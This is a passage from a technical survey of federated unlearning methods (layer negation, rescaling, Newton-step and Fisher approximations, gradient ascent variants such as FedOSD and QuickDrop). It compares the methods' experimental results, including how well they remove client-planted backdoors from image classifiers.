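When Khalil and colleagues compared layers of the vision transformer, negating the one that first converts image patches into numbers worked best. Negating part of the first attention layer, which relates the patches to one another, worked less well, and the same change in the next layer produced much less forgetting. Negating the weights that encode each patch's position had about the same final result as fine-tuning alone. Early layers seem to work best because every later layer was trained on their output and has to adapt. Negating several layers can increase forgetting but slows recovery. If the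 server negates both a convolution and the normalisation directly after it, the two changes cancel out.

They also tried other ways of damaging the layer that converts the patches. New random weights and added noise did little better than fine-tuning alone, flipping or rotating the filters helped slightly, and negation was clearly best. In theory, negation produces 100% of the maximum change and random weights produce 68%, but this difference seems too small to explain the results. A possible reason is that a random first layer contains nothing useful, so fine-tuning rebuilds the features that the intact later layers already use. A negated layer still contains useful features with their signs reversed, so it may be easier for the later layers to change instead.

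The poor result for random weights need not conflict with FedMemPrune's success, because FedMemPrune selects its 30–85% from the whole network, so the later layers can't function as they did before. The main evidence for both methods comes from small image datasets, and Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested NoT on larger ones such as ImageNet.

### Rescaling and blending

A server can also shrink or enlarge weights and updates. In the running example, multiplying the old model by about 0.27 would give the right answer, 1. But the server would have to know that answer already to choose the factor, so practical methods need another way to decide how much to scale.

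Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning With Momentum Degradation*, use a second model to guide unlearning. Their method, MoDe, has two phases, which Romandini and colleagues call knowledge erasure and memory guidance. In the first, the server gradually moves the old model's weights towards those of a "degradation model" that started from random values. In the second, the unlearned model trains on pseudo-labels, which are the degradation model's predictions for the target data, so that it treats the data roughly as a less informed model would. The same procedure can also remove a class.

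Suppose clients one and two have trained a degradation model for two rounds, taking it to 0.75. Moving the old model halfway towards it gives 2.25. The degradation model is much closer to 1, so keeping it and discarding the old one would make more sense here. With a neural network, blending may preserve useful features that a briefly trained model lacks. But if the two models lie in separate basins, a point between them may perform poorly, so blending can be another form of damage that later training has to repair. MoDe also has to train a second model, and the pseudo-labels are useful only while someone still holds the target data.

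In scale-to-unlearn (S2U), the server instead shrinks the departing client's update and enlarges the others' before adding them to the model. *VeriFi* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced S2U as part of a platform that lets departing clients check whether unlearning has happened. Gao, Ma and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods with five ways of checking, and judged S2U combined with one of their own checks to be the most promising. This check doesn't interfere with training or require access to the model's weights. According to *PrivEraserVerify* (2026), *VeriFi* does not address efficiency or provide privacy guarantees.

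In the running example, when the model is at 3.75, clients one and two would send updates of −1.875 and −0.875, and client three would send +3.125. If the server ignores client three and averages the other two, the model moves to 2.375, which is one round of ordinary fine-tuning. Doubling that average moves the model to 1 instead. Quadrupling it moves the model to −1.75, as far from 1 as it was at the start, and any larger factor leaves it farther away.

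Once the server has reduced client three's update to zero, enlarging the other updates is the same as fine-tuning with a larger step. The larger step can save rounds if the original was smaller than necessary, but the right scaling factor depends on the curvature of the loss. If the server shrinks client three's update without reducing it to zero, that update still pulls the model towards 10.

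## Estimating the retrained model from curvature

Loss approximation methods use the curvature of the loss to calculate how far to move the model's parameters, so nobody has to guess a scaling factor. If the calculation is accurate, one step produces the model that retraining would have produced.

### The Newton step

Let w* be the trained model and F the remaining clients' average loss. Close to w*, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

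F(w) ≈ F(w*) + gᵀ(w − w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

Here g is the gradient of F at w*, and H is the Hessian. The gradient is not zero, because the original training minimised a different loss, one that included the target client. At the lowest point of the approximation, the slope g + H(w − w*) is zero, so

w = w* − H⁻¹g

This is one step of Newton's method. In the running example, training until convergence takes the model to 4. The remaining clients' average loss has slope 3 and curvature 1 there, so the step leads to 4 − 3/1 = 1, which is the retrained model. From 3.75, the model after four rounds, the slope is 2.75 and the step again ends at 1. Both results are exact because the example's loss is quadratic.

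We can also compute g from the target client's gradient instead of the remaining clients' gradients. Once training has converged, the gradients of all N clients add up to zero, so the remaining clients' average gradient is −1/(N − 1) times the target's. Client three's gradient at 4 is −6, which gives g = 3 as before. This version depends on convergence. At 3.75, where training has not yet converged, the three gradients add up to −0.75, and the step ends at 0.625 instead of 1.

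### What goes wrong in a neural network

A network's loss is not quadratic, so the curvature at w* describes only its surroundings. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, derive a limit on the resulting error when each client deletes m of its n records:

error ≤ 2ML²m² / (λ³n²)

L limits the size of any record's gradient, λ is the smallest curvature in any direction, and M limits how fast the Hessian changes with the parameters. A quadratic loss has M = 0, so the estimate has no error. Deleting twice as many records quadruples the error bound, and halving λ multiplies it by eight.

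The bound holds only for strongly convex losses. Wei and colleagues include a remainder term for the approximation error in their Newton estimate, then drop it as negligible. But their experiments found the original and retrained networks in separate basins, and a Newton step moves toward the minimum of the basin it starts in. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses a related failure that occurs when the deleted data differ in distribution from the rest, as they normally do when a client leaves a non-IID federation.

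H⁻¹ may also be unusable. If the loss is flat in some direction, H is singular and has no inverse. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, H is indefinite and the Newton step moves towards a maximum along that direction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction but also shortens the step. In the running example, adding 1 would halve the step and leave the model at 2.5.

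Finally, H is far too large to store. For ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, H has roughly 120 trillion entries, or nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

### Cheaper stand-ins for the Hessian

The simplest shortcut keeps only the diagonal of H, one number per weight, and ignores how the weights interact. Suppose a model has two weights, with

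H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and g = (1, 0)

The full calculation gives H⁻¹g ≈ (5.26, −4.74), while the diagonal gives (1, 0). The loss has no slope along the second weight, so the diagonal method does not change it. But changing the first weight creates a slope along the second, and the best step moves both a long way in opposite directions. The diagonal step achieves 19% of the possible reduction in loss. Repeating it with fresh gradients removes only 10% of the remaining error each time, so a diagonal method needs many steps to get where the full Newton method gets in one.

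A second shortcut replaces second derivatives with squared gradients, which training produces anyway. The Fisher information matrix averages the products of gradients over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For common losses, it is a well-founded approximation to the Hessian. Many programs instead use the labels in the training data, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature, and they argue that the conditions under which it would are unlikely to hold in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already called the empirical Fisher a questionable choice of curvature matrix.

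If each client in the running example holds one record and the model predicts a bell curve around w with standard deviation 1, the true Fisher information is 1 everywhere, the same as the Hessian. But the empirical Fisher for clients one and two at w = 4 is (4² + 2²)/2 = 10. Dividing the slope of 3 by 10 moves the model only to 3.7.

### Rapid retraining

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Federated Learning*, use both shortcuts together. Their method, rapid retraining, is the standard example of the loss approximation family. They start from the Newton step but reject L-BFGS, which FedRecover uses, because it needs stored history and in their view works well only for small models. The algorithm goes as follows:

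1. Clients with deletion requests delete the records in question.
2. The server reinitialises the global model and sends it to all clients.
3. Each client trains on its remaining data. For every batch, it computes the gradient and the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix.
4. The client updates two running averages: m, of the gradients, and v, the root mean square of the Fisher diagonals. It then changes each weight in proportion to −m/v. This is the momentum that Liu and colleagues add to steady the noisy curvature estimates.
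5. The server averages the clients' models and starts the next round from step 3.

The method therefore has all clients train again from the beginning, for up to 200 rounds in the experiments, and uses curvature only to speed up that training. Although the derivation expands the loss around the trained model, the algorithm discards that model rather than applying a single correction to it.

Restarting helps with forgetting. The new model starts from fresh weights and no client trains on the deleted records, so those records cannot influence it. It is still unclear how much time the method saves.

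Liu and colleagues tested the method with ten clients that held equal shares of the data and all took part in every round. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after 2% of the data was deleted.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary retraining | Rapid retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 98.39 | 98.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional | 90.96 | 90.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 67.33 | 67.75 |
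| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 96.41 | 95.98 |

Rapid retraining was 7.1 times as fast as ordinary retraining on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, it was 9.1 times as fast according to the paper's introduction and 9.6 times according to its results. A round took about as long with either method, so the speedup came from needing fewer rounds. The speedup was largest with big batches.

The comparison doesn't establish that curvature caused the speedup, because the only baseline was retraining with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Liu and colleagues took their momentum formulas from Adam, a standard optimiser that also scales each weight's step by squared gradients. Retraining with Adam might have been just as fast. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods based on the empirical Fisher succeed by adapting to noise in the gradients rather than curvature.

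The convergence theorem assumes that the curvature of the loss lies between μ and ρ in every direction, with μ above zero, and that a constant ε₀² limits every gradient. It reads

f(wₜ₊₁) − f(w*) ≤ −(μ / 2ρ²) ε₀²

This cannot be right if w* is the minimum, because no model can have a loss below it. The proof treats an upper bound on the gradient as a lower bound. Its earlier steps do show that a Newton step scaled by μ/ρ lowers the loss by at least μ/(2ρ²) times the squared length of the gradient, so each step multiplies the gap to the minimum by at most 1 − μ²/ρ². This result covers only plain Newton steps on a single loss, without momentum or averaging across clients. In the accompanying lemma, the Fisher approximation becomes exact when averaged over the model's own predictions, but the algorithm uses the real labels.

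### Making the loss quadratic

Jin and colleagues take the opposite approach and change the model until the Newton step fits it. Their framework, forgettable federated linear learning (F²L², also written 2F2L), replaces the network f with a linear approximation around pre-trained weights w₀:

f̃(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The output is now linear in the weights, so a squared-error loss is quadratic and has the same Hessian everywhere. Suppose a network's output for some input is w², and w₀ = 2. The linear version is 4 + 4(w − 2). At w = 2.1 it gives 4.4 instead of 4.41, but at w = 3 it gives 8 instead of 9. Pre-training therefore has to bring w₀ close to the final model. A penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² keeps the curvature at μ or more in every direction, so H is always invertible.

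Clients train this model with ordinary federated averaging. Removal then takes place entirely on the server:

1. The server averages the remaining clients' gradients, which every client sent at the end of training. This gives g.
2. It estimates H from its own dataset. For the linear model, H depends on the inputs and on w₀, but not on the labels or the current weights.
3. It uses SGD to find the vector v that minimises ½vᵀHv − gᵀv. The answer is v = H⁻¹g, and the server never has to write out H.
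4. It subtracts v from the global model.

Jin and colleagues prove a bound on the expected squared distance between the result and a retrained linear model. The bound adds up three errors: federated averaging stops short of the true minimum, SGD solves step 3 only approximately, and the server's data differ from the remaining clients' data. As with Starfish, "certified" refers only to this bound on distance.

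The first error term grows with disagreement among the clients. In the running example, that term alone allows a distance of about 12, although the whole correction has length 3. The bound is informative only when clients hold similar data, which the proof assumes.

In the experiments, one client planted a backdoor and the server then removed that client. Each cell gives test accuracy and then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent.

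| Dataset | F²L² | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.1 / 7.2 | 96.3 / 3.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4 / 7.3 | 86.6 / 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.2 / 17.8 | 65.1 / 12.3 |
| DomainNet | 89.7 / 7.6 | 89.7 / 8.9 |
| ImageNet (20 classes) | 93.1 / 6.1 | 93.1 / 5.5 |
| Flowers | 95.3 / 6.0 | 97.1 / 12.5 |

For the last three datasets, Jin and colleagues kept a large pre-trained image model (CLIP or BLIP2) frozen and trained only a final linear layer. This layer is linear in its weights, so the method does not approximate the network. This is the method's most natural use, and its results are close to those of retraining.

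The loss of six points on MNIST is surprising for such an easy dataset. FedEraser kept 95.0% accuracy on MNIST and reduced the backdoor to 9.3%. On non-IID versions of MNIST, F²L² fell between four and nine points short of retraining. The penalty μ may partly explain these losses. The best value was 0.01 on MNIST, while CIFAR-10 needed 1 or more. An operator would have to choose μ without a retrained model to compare against.

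The evidence of forgetting comes only from backdoors. Jin and colleagues also ran 27 membership inference experiments but judged the test unsuitable because their linear models barely overfitted the training data.

Linearisation itself reduced accuracy only slightly in a direct comparison with conventional training, from 97.3% to 96.1% on MNIST, from 87.4% to 86.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 62.2% to 60.4% on CIFAR-10. But 62.2% is low for CIFAR-10, where the retrained ResNet-18 in the NoT experiments reached 87.7%. A stronger network might lose more accuracy from linearisation.

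Jin and colleagues also checked whether a small server dataset is enough to estimate the Hessian. With 1% of the data, the curvature differed from the full-data value by at most 0.4%, but they measured it along only one direction. In the two-weight example, raising the 0.9 entries to 0.95 leaves the curvature along the first weight unchanged at 1 but nearly doubles H⁻¹g, from (5.26, −4.74) to (10.26, −9.74). Inversion magnifies errors in the directions of least curvature, and a measurement along one direction can easily miss those errors.

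### Newton corrections for ordinary networks

Conjugate gradient, a standard method for solving Hv = g, accounts for interactions between weights without storing H. It needs only products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. In the two-weight example, its first iteration gives (1, 0), the same as the diagonal method, and its second gives the exact answer.

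Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, apply this to federated unlearning. The target client runs ten iterations on its own data, with damping, and sends the server one correction. Ten iterations may be far too few, because their error formula depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. At a ratio of 10,000, it still allows an error 1.6 times as large as the answer after ten iterations.

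The method removed one of ten clients from a CIFAR-10 model about 48 times as fast as retraining. Accuracy was then 71.2%, and membership inference succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 85% before removal and 50% after retraining. The method did much worse on the backdoor test, reducing the backdoor's success rate only from 84.4% to 71.4%, while retraining reduced it to 9.6%. The correction took 4.3 seconds instead of 31 minutes. The backdoor test is the more convincing one here because only the target client introduced the backdoor.

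Mahdavi and colleagues describe the method as a first line of defence before retraining, which seems generous for a correction that leaves most of the backdoor working. The algorithm caps the length of the correction, apparently at a small fraction of the model's size, which may help explain the result. Another possible cause is a sign error in the printed formula, which subtracts H⁻¹ times the forgotten data's gradient instead of adding it. In the running example, that would push the model from 4 towards client three's value of 10, though the code may use the correct sign.

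Wu and colleagues designed their method for federations without a server, in which clients exchange models only with their neighbours. A client that deletes records calculates a Newton correction, adds Gaussian noise and passes the result through the network. Every client then applies it, scaled by 1/N. To save memory, the clients can replace the Hessian with an empirical Fisher matrix. To remove a whole client, the printed procedure divides by N − 1 and then again by N, which would move the running example's model only from 4 to 3.

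With one round of fine-tuning, the method took up to 97% less time than retraining. After each client in a ring-shaped network deleted a tenth of its CIFAR-10 records, accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 59.0% for retraining. With non-IID data, the figures were 45.1% and 51.7%.

The results for class removal suggest that the method sometimes fails to forget. When all clients deleted the digit 0 from MNIST, the retrained model's test accuracy was 78.1% in the non-IID case, because it could no longer recognise about a tenth of the test images. The unlearned model scored 86.3%, close to the 87% scored by models that had kept all ten digits. It most likely still recognised zeros, though Wu and colleagues count its score as good performance. The model was a logistic regression, which has a convex loss, so the theory should have suited it well. The cause may be the Fisher shortcut or the change in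 distribution when a whole class is removed.

The combination of a Newton step and noise comes from centralised unlearning, and *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) traces it to a 2021 proposal by Sekhari and colleagues. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows several second-order steps before the noise is added, so later steps can correct what the first one missed. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) covers a series of deletions, where each Newton step starts from the previous approximate result. One question in that setting is whether the operator may secretly keep the model without noise and start the next deletion from it. In a federation, each extra step would normally require new gradients from the clients.

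### Using curvature to choose weights

Curvature can also indicate which weights to change without determining their new values. In *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025), every client computes the diagonal of the Hessian for its target data and its remaining data. The server scores each weight by dividing its curvature for the target data by its curvature for all data and squaring the result. It resets the highest-scoring weights to their initial values, and the remaining clients then train briefly. Because the removal is a reset, the method belongs with weight manipulation.

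Balordi and colleagues also reset the same number of weights at random in each layer, a control that the FedMemPrune experiments lacked. Choosing weights by curvature worked better than random choice when clients held different data, but about equally well when they held similar data. In one CIFAR-10 test, five clients each held one class that no other client had. Resetting about 4% of the weights reduced accuracy on the target data to 10.5%, but test accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 73.2% for retraining. When clients held similar data, test accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 77.8% for retraining.

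*FIRM* (2026) uses the diagonal empirical Fisher in a similar way for federated language models. Each client computes it at the shared pre-trained weights to estimate how sensitive its loss is to each weight. The direction of the change comes from the clients' own training, where departing clients train to forget and the others train to preserve what the model knows. Scaling errors in the Fisher matrix should matter less here than in a Newton step, where they directly change how far the model moves.

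## Training in reverse on the data to be forgotten

Training lowered the loss on the target client's data, so the most direct way to undo it is to raise that loss again. In gradient ascent, the target client takes ordinary training steps with the sign reversed:

w ← w + η∇Fᵤ(w)

Here Fᵤ is the target client's loss and η is the step size. The client needs only its own data and the current model, not stored history or curvature information. It can also run gradient ascent on only a few of its records, so the same procedure works for removing individual samples.

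### Why ascent has no natural stopping point

Ordinary training slows down near a minimum because the gradient shrinks there, but ascent usually has no maximum to settle at. In the running example, client three's gradient is w − 10, so each ascent step of size 0.5 multiplies the model's distance from 10 by 1.5. Starting from the fully trained model at 4, ascent moves to 1, then to −3.5 and −10.25. The first step reaches the retrained model exactly, and every later step moves further from it.

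The first step works because it equals a Newton step on the remaining clients' loss. At convergence, the remaining clients' average gradient is −1/(N − 1) times the target's. If the loss has curvature 1 in every direction, as in the running example, the Newton step is therefore an ascent step of size 1/(N − 1), or 0.5 for three clients. A neural network's loss does not have this curvature.

A model with one weight also has only one line to move along, so ascent must pass the right answer, but with more weights it generally misses. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the Newton step changes the weights by (−5.26, +4.74), while ascent starts in the direction (−1, 0), 42 degrees from the Newton step. A straight path in that direction starts 7.08 from the estimated minimum and never comes closer than 4.74.

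The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, warn that several steps of gradient ascent are likely to produce an arbitrary model, much like a random one.

In *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the problems with reverse training to exploding gradients. If p is the probability the model gives the correct label, the derivative of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, which grows without limit in size as p approaches 0. This explanation is incomplete. A network computes p from raw scores, and the derivative with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, which never exceeds 1 in size. However,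 its size approaches 1 as forgetting succeeds, so the steps get larger. The weights keep growing, and large weights can magnify the gradients in other layers.

Even when stopped at the right time, gradient ascent can damage features that the target's pictures share with other clients' pictures, because damaging them is an easy way to raise the target's loss. Wei and colleagues object that ascent methods try to remove this shared knowledge too, which is unfair to the clients whose data most resembles the target's, since they lose the most accuracy.

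### Keeping the model inside a ball

Halimi and colleagues limit how far ascent can go. They designed their method for a small federation of organisations, such as hospitals or banks, in which every client takes part in every round:

1. The target client computes a reference model, which is the average of the other clients' last local models. It knows the global model w and its own last local model wᵤ, so with equal shares of data it can work this out alone:

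   w_ref = (N·w − wᵤ) / (N − 1)

2. Starting from w_ref, it takes ascent steps on its own data. If a step leaves the ball of radius δ around w_ref, the client moves the model back to the nearest point in the ball. This is called projection.
3. It can stop early, depending on how far the model is from wᵤ.
4. The server sends the result to the remaining clients, who do recovery training from there.

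In the running example, the clients' last local models are 2, 3 and 7, so w_ref, the average without client three, is 2.5. Leaving out client three's model removes only its last update, so its earlier influence remains. The first ascent step would move the model from 2.5 to −1.25, but a ball of radius 2 around w_ref stops it at 0.5. With a radius of 1.5 the model would end at exactly 1, and with a radius of 4 it would end at −1.5. The result depends on the radius because ascent reaches the edge of the ball each time.

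Halimi and colleagues set δ to a third of the average distance between w_ref and ten random models, to keep the result closer to the reference than to a random model. They chose the early-stopping threshold τ by searching between 2 and 6. Their printed algorithm stops when the distance to wᵤ falls below τ, but ascent normally increases that distance (from 4.5 to 6.5 in the example), so they probably meant "rises above τ".

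The server uses the departing client's model as the new global model instead of averaging it with others, which avoids diluting the correction. However, this also lets the departing client choose the model that everyone else continues from, so the method is unsuitable for removing an attacker.

The experiments used MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-10, with five or ten clients. In the five-client case, 66% of the target client's images carried a backdoor. After one round of recovery on MNIST, accuracy on clean images was 95.3% and the backdoor worked 11.4% of the time. Retraining needed more than five rounds to reach similar figures. Membership inference attacks were about as successful as they were against the retrained model.

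Clients uploaded 167 MB to reach 98.13% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 453 MB for retraining. The largest saving on any dataset was 24-fold. In a second test, the target client held mirror-image pictures with their labels unchanged, and the saving on MNIST was smaller, at 566 MB against 1,039 MB. Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of this test because a model retrained without the mirrored pictures still classified 71% of them correctly, about the same share as for ordinary pictures. Wei and colleagues want to preserve this overlap between clients.

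Halimi and colleagues compared their method only with retraining. A comparison with recovery training from w_ref without ascent would have shown how much the ascent contributed. They also measured backdoor removal after a single round of recovery, which matters a great deal.

### Penalising changes to important weights

A penalty can replace the hard boundary of a ball. Leijie Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: Guarantee the Right of Clients to Forget*, proposed EWC-SGA, which combines stochastic gradient ascent with elastic weight consolidation. The latter comes from continual learning, where a network has to learn new tasks without losing old ones. In its standard form, it turns ascent into the problem of maximising

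Fᵤ(w) − (λ/2) Σⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ − wⱼ*)²

Here w* is the model before unlearning, Iⱼ is the Fisher information of weight j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight increases with its Fisher information, so weights with low Fisher information can change almost freely.

In the running example, with a Fisher information of 1, the model still diverges if λ is 1 or less. A larger λ makes it settle, but the operator has to choose the right λ for it to settle at the correct answer, which is 1. The model settles at −2 if λ is 2, at 1 if λ is 3, and near 4 if λ is very large.

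*Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) also uses a refined version of elastic weight consolidation to preserve what the model learned from the remaining data. It replaces gradient ascent with new "memories" that a teacher and a student model generate to overwrite the old ones.

### Avoiding the directions that other data uses

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace based Federated Unlearning*, protect directions instead of individual weights. Their method, SFU, relies on a simple property of a network layer. The layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so changing W by ΔW changes the output by ΔW·x. If ΔW·x is zero for every input that the remaining clients' data produces, their outputs stay the same. SFU looks for changes of this kind:

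1. Each remaining client runs a sample of its data through the model and sends the server the inputs that reach each layer.
2. For each layer, the server combines these inputs into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of them.
3. The target client performs gradient ascent and sends its update.
4. The server removes the part of the update that lies along those directions and applies the rest.

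Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the remaining data always produces equal values for both, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). Ascent alone would change the two weights by (3, 1). The part of this change along the protected direction, (1, 1), is (2, 2), so SFU removes it and applies only (1, −1). The output for (1, 1) does not change, while the output for a target input of (1, 0) rises by 1.

On CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, plain ascent reduced test accuracy from 37.5% to 20.1%, while SFU kept it at 36.3%. Both methods nearly eliminated the backdoor. SFU protected accuracy much less well on a small ResNet, where it reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy from 39.7% to 26.8%, while plain ascent left it at 37.6%. On CIFAR-10, SFU reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 76.1% to 44.6%. Plain ascent left it at 73.6%, but the backdoor still worked 66% of the time.

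SFU also exposes the remaining clients' data. Each client multiplies its inputs by a random factor before sending them, which Li, Shen and colleagues describe as differential privacy. But this changes only the length of each vector. In a fully connected network, the first layer's inputs are the pictures, so the server would receive recognisable pictures with altered brightness. Pan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could easily recover the original data.

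### FedOSD: a bounded loss and an orthogonal step

Pan and colleagues designed FedOSD to fix both the runaway loss and the damage to other clients, without asking anyone to upload layer inputs. For the first problem, the target client replaces cross-entropy with

L = −log(1 − p/2)

and minimises it by ordinary gradient descent. This loss falls from 0.69 at p = 1 to zero at p = 0, so it has a floor. Its derivative with respect to the correct label's score is p(1 − p)/(2 − p), which is zero at both ends and never exceeds about 0.17. Forgetting therefore starts gently and slows down as it succeeds.

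Without the division by 2, the derivative would be p, which is close to 1 for a confident model, so the largest steps would come first. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, the gradients exploded at the start and accuracy on the remaining clients' data fell sharply.

The loss now has a stopping point, but it may not be the right one. It pushes the probability of the correct label to zero, whereas a retrained model would still recognise many of the target's ordinary pictures. This difference doesn't show up when the target's data contains a backdoor, because the label treated as correct is then the attacker's false one, which the model should stop predicting.

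For the second problem, the server collects a gradient gᵢ from each remaining client and the gradient gᵤ of the new loss from the target. It then looks for the step d that is closest in direction to −gᵤ while being orthogonal to every gᵢ. If G is the matrix whose rows are the remaining clients' gradients, this is

d = −‖gᵤ‖ · v / ‖v‖, where v = gᵤ − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁺G gᵤ

The symbol ⁺ denotes a pseudoinverse, which also works when GGᵀ has no ordinary inverse. The last factors give d the same length as gᵤ. (The scaling constant that Pan and colleagues print has an exponent of 4 where 3 is needed, and would give d a length of ‖gᵤ‖² instead.)

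For example, let gᵤ = (3, 4) and let the only remaining client have the gradient (1, 0). Removing the part along (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Reversing it and restoring the original length of 5 gives d = (0, −5). A small step in this direction leaves the remaining client's loss almost unchanged. GGᵀ has only one row and column per remaining client, so the calculation takes little compute even for a large network.

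FedOSD's protection is also much looser than SFU's. With nine remaining clients, it rules out at most nine directions among perhaps millions, and it protects each client's average loss rather than the model's output on individual records. The protection holds only for small steps, so the server recomputes d every round.

Pan and colleagues tested the contribution of each part of FedOSD on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, each holding half of the classes. Before recovery, the full method reduced accuracy on the remaining clients' data from 65.8% to 60.2% and removed the backdoor completely. Accuracy fell to 39.1% when the server used −gᵤ directly, and to 22.4% when the target client used ordinary ascent instead of the bounded loss. A randomly chosen orthogonal direction still gave 56.6% accuracy and a backdoor success rate of 0.9%, so avoiding conflict seems to matter more than finding the closest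 direction.

A variant of FedOSD took steps that lowered the remaining clients' losses as well as the target's new loss. Accuracy rose to 69.7%, but the backdoor still worked 33.1% of the time. This supports FedOSD's use of orthogonal steps, although they can be too restrictive. In the running example, moving from 4 to 1 would lower the losses of both remaining clients, but the model has only one weight, so no direction is orthogonal to their gradients. FedOSD and SFU would both stay at 4.

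### Synthetic data for ascent and protection

Ascent and recovery on full datasets still take considerable computation. Dhasade, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *QuickDrop*, reduce it by having each client prepare a small synthetic dataset during the original training. The client starts with a random 1% of its real pictures and gradually alters them so that they produce nearly the same gradients as the full dataset. In symbols, client i looks for the synthetic set Sᵢ that minimises

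Σ D(∇L(w; Sᵢ), ∇L(w; Dᵢ))

Here Dᵢ is the client's real data, D(·,·) measures the distance between two gradients, and the sum runs over all the models w the client passes through in training. The client already computes the gradients on the real data during training, so it can reuse them.

When a request arrives, the clients concerned do one round of gradient ascent on the synthetic versions of the data to be forgotten. All clients that still have data to keep, including any that did the ascent, then do two rounds of recovery training on their remaining synthetic data, mixed with an equal number of real images. The table shows the results of removing one class from a CIFAR-10 model trained by ten clients on non-IID data.

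| Method | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.81% | 74.95% | 7,240 |
| Ascent on real data | 1.03% | 74.83% | 1,047 |
| QuickDrop | 0.85% | 70.48% | 15.6 |

QuickDrop was 464 times as fast as retraining, but accuracy on the other classes was 4.5 percentage points lower. Gradient ascent reduced that accuracy to 37.7%, so the short recovery phase had to reverse a large drop. Dhasade and colleagues report that refining the synthetic data further can nearly close the gap, with more computation.

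As with stored-history methods, clients have to prepare before any unlearning request arrives. QuickDrop also lets clients relearn forgotten data by training on the synthetic copy. A client that wants its data permanently erased therefore has to delete that copy too, especially since the synthetic images started as real ones.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, use synthetic data to protect what the model should keep. The server trains a generator that produces artificial pictures of each class, guided only by how the finished global model classifies them. The target client then computes two gradients, g_tar on its own data and g_ref on the artificial pictures, and takes the ascent step

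d = g_tar − (max(0, g_tar · g_ref) / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

If the ascent direction would raise the loss on the artificial pictures, the formula removes just enough of that direction to prevent the increase, at least for small steps. Otherwise it leaves the direction unchanged. Unlike FedOSD, FedCARE therefore allows steps that help the remaining clients.

This can give ascent a sensible stopping point. Suppose the artificial data in the running example perfectly represented clients one and two. With a step size of 0.1, ascent would move from 4 through 3.4, 2.74, 2.01 and 1.22 to 0.34. Any further step would raise the reference loss, so ascent would stop there, slightly past the right answer.

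But the generator learns from a model that client three helped to train. If the artificial data reproduced that model's bias toward 4, ascent would stop after one step, at 3.4. Protection and forgetting therefore both depend on how much the artificial data reflects what the model learned from client three.

In a CIFAR-10 test with a ResNet-18 and non-IID data, FedCARE's projection prevented both excessive forgetting and damage to unrelated classes. Accuracy on the classes that the target client held was 78.5% with FedCARE and 78.6% with retraining. Without the projection, it was 67.0%, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 81.3% to 77.2%.

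### How recovery training brings the forgotten data back

Recovery training can undo the removal. Li, Shen and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they tested plain ascent on CIFAR-100. In the small convolutional network, ascent cut the backdoor's success rate from 97.8% to 1.4%, but ten rounds of recovery raised it to 51.4%. The remaining clients had no backdoored pictures, so their data could not have reintroduced the backdoor. Li, Shen and colleagues concluded that ascent had left the model close to the original, and that further training easily moved it back.

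Accuracy on the target's data can also rise legitimately, because other clients hold similar pictures. Pan and colleagues distinguish this improvement, which needs no intervention, from "model reverting", in which the weights move back towards the original model. A backdoor helps to tell the two apart.

Pan and colleagues tested the methods with up to 100 rounds of unlearning and 200 rounds in total. Ten clients each held half of the classes. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the remaining clients' test data, then the backdoor's success rate, both as percentages.

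| Method | Fashion-MNIST, after removal | Fashion-MNIST, after recovery | CIFAR-10, after removal | CIFAR-10, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halimi and colleagues | 17.8 / 0 | 87.5 / 74.5 | 38.8 / 0 | 65.8 / 60.2 |
| EWC-SGA | 23.3 / 0 | 86.9 / 40.0 | 38.1 / 0 | 65.2 / 59.2 |
| SFU | 21.8 / 19.8 | 84.6 / 56.3 | not tested | not tested |
| FedOSD | 80.6 / 0 | 87.4 / 2.1 | 60.2 / 0 | 65.9 / 1.6 |

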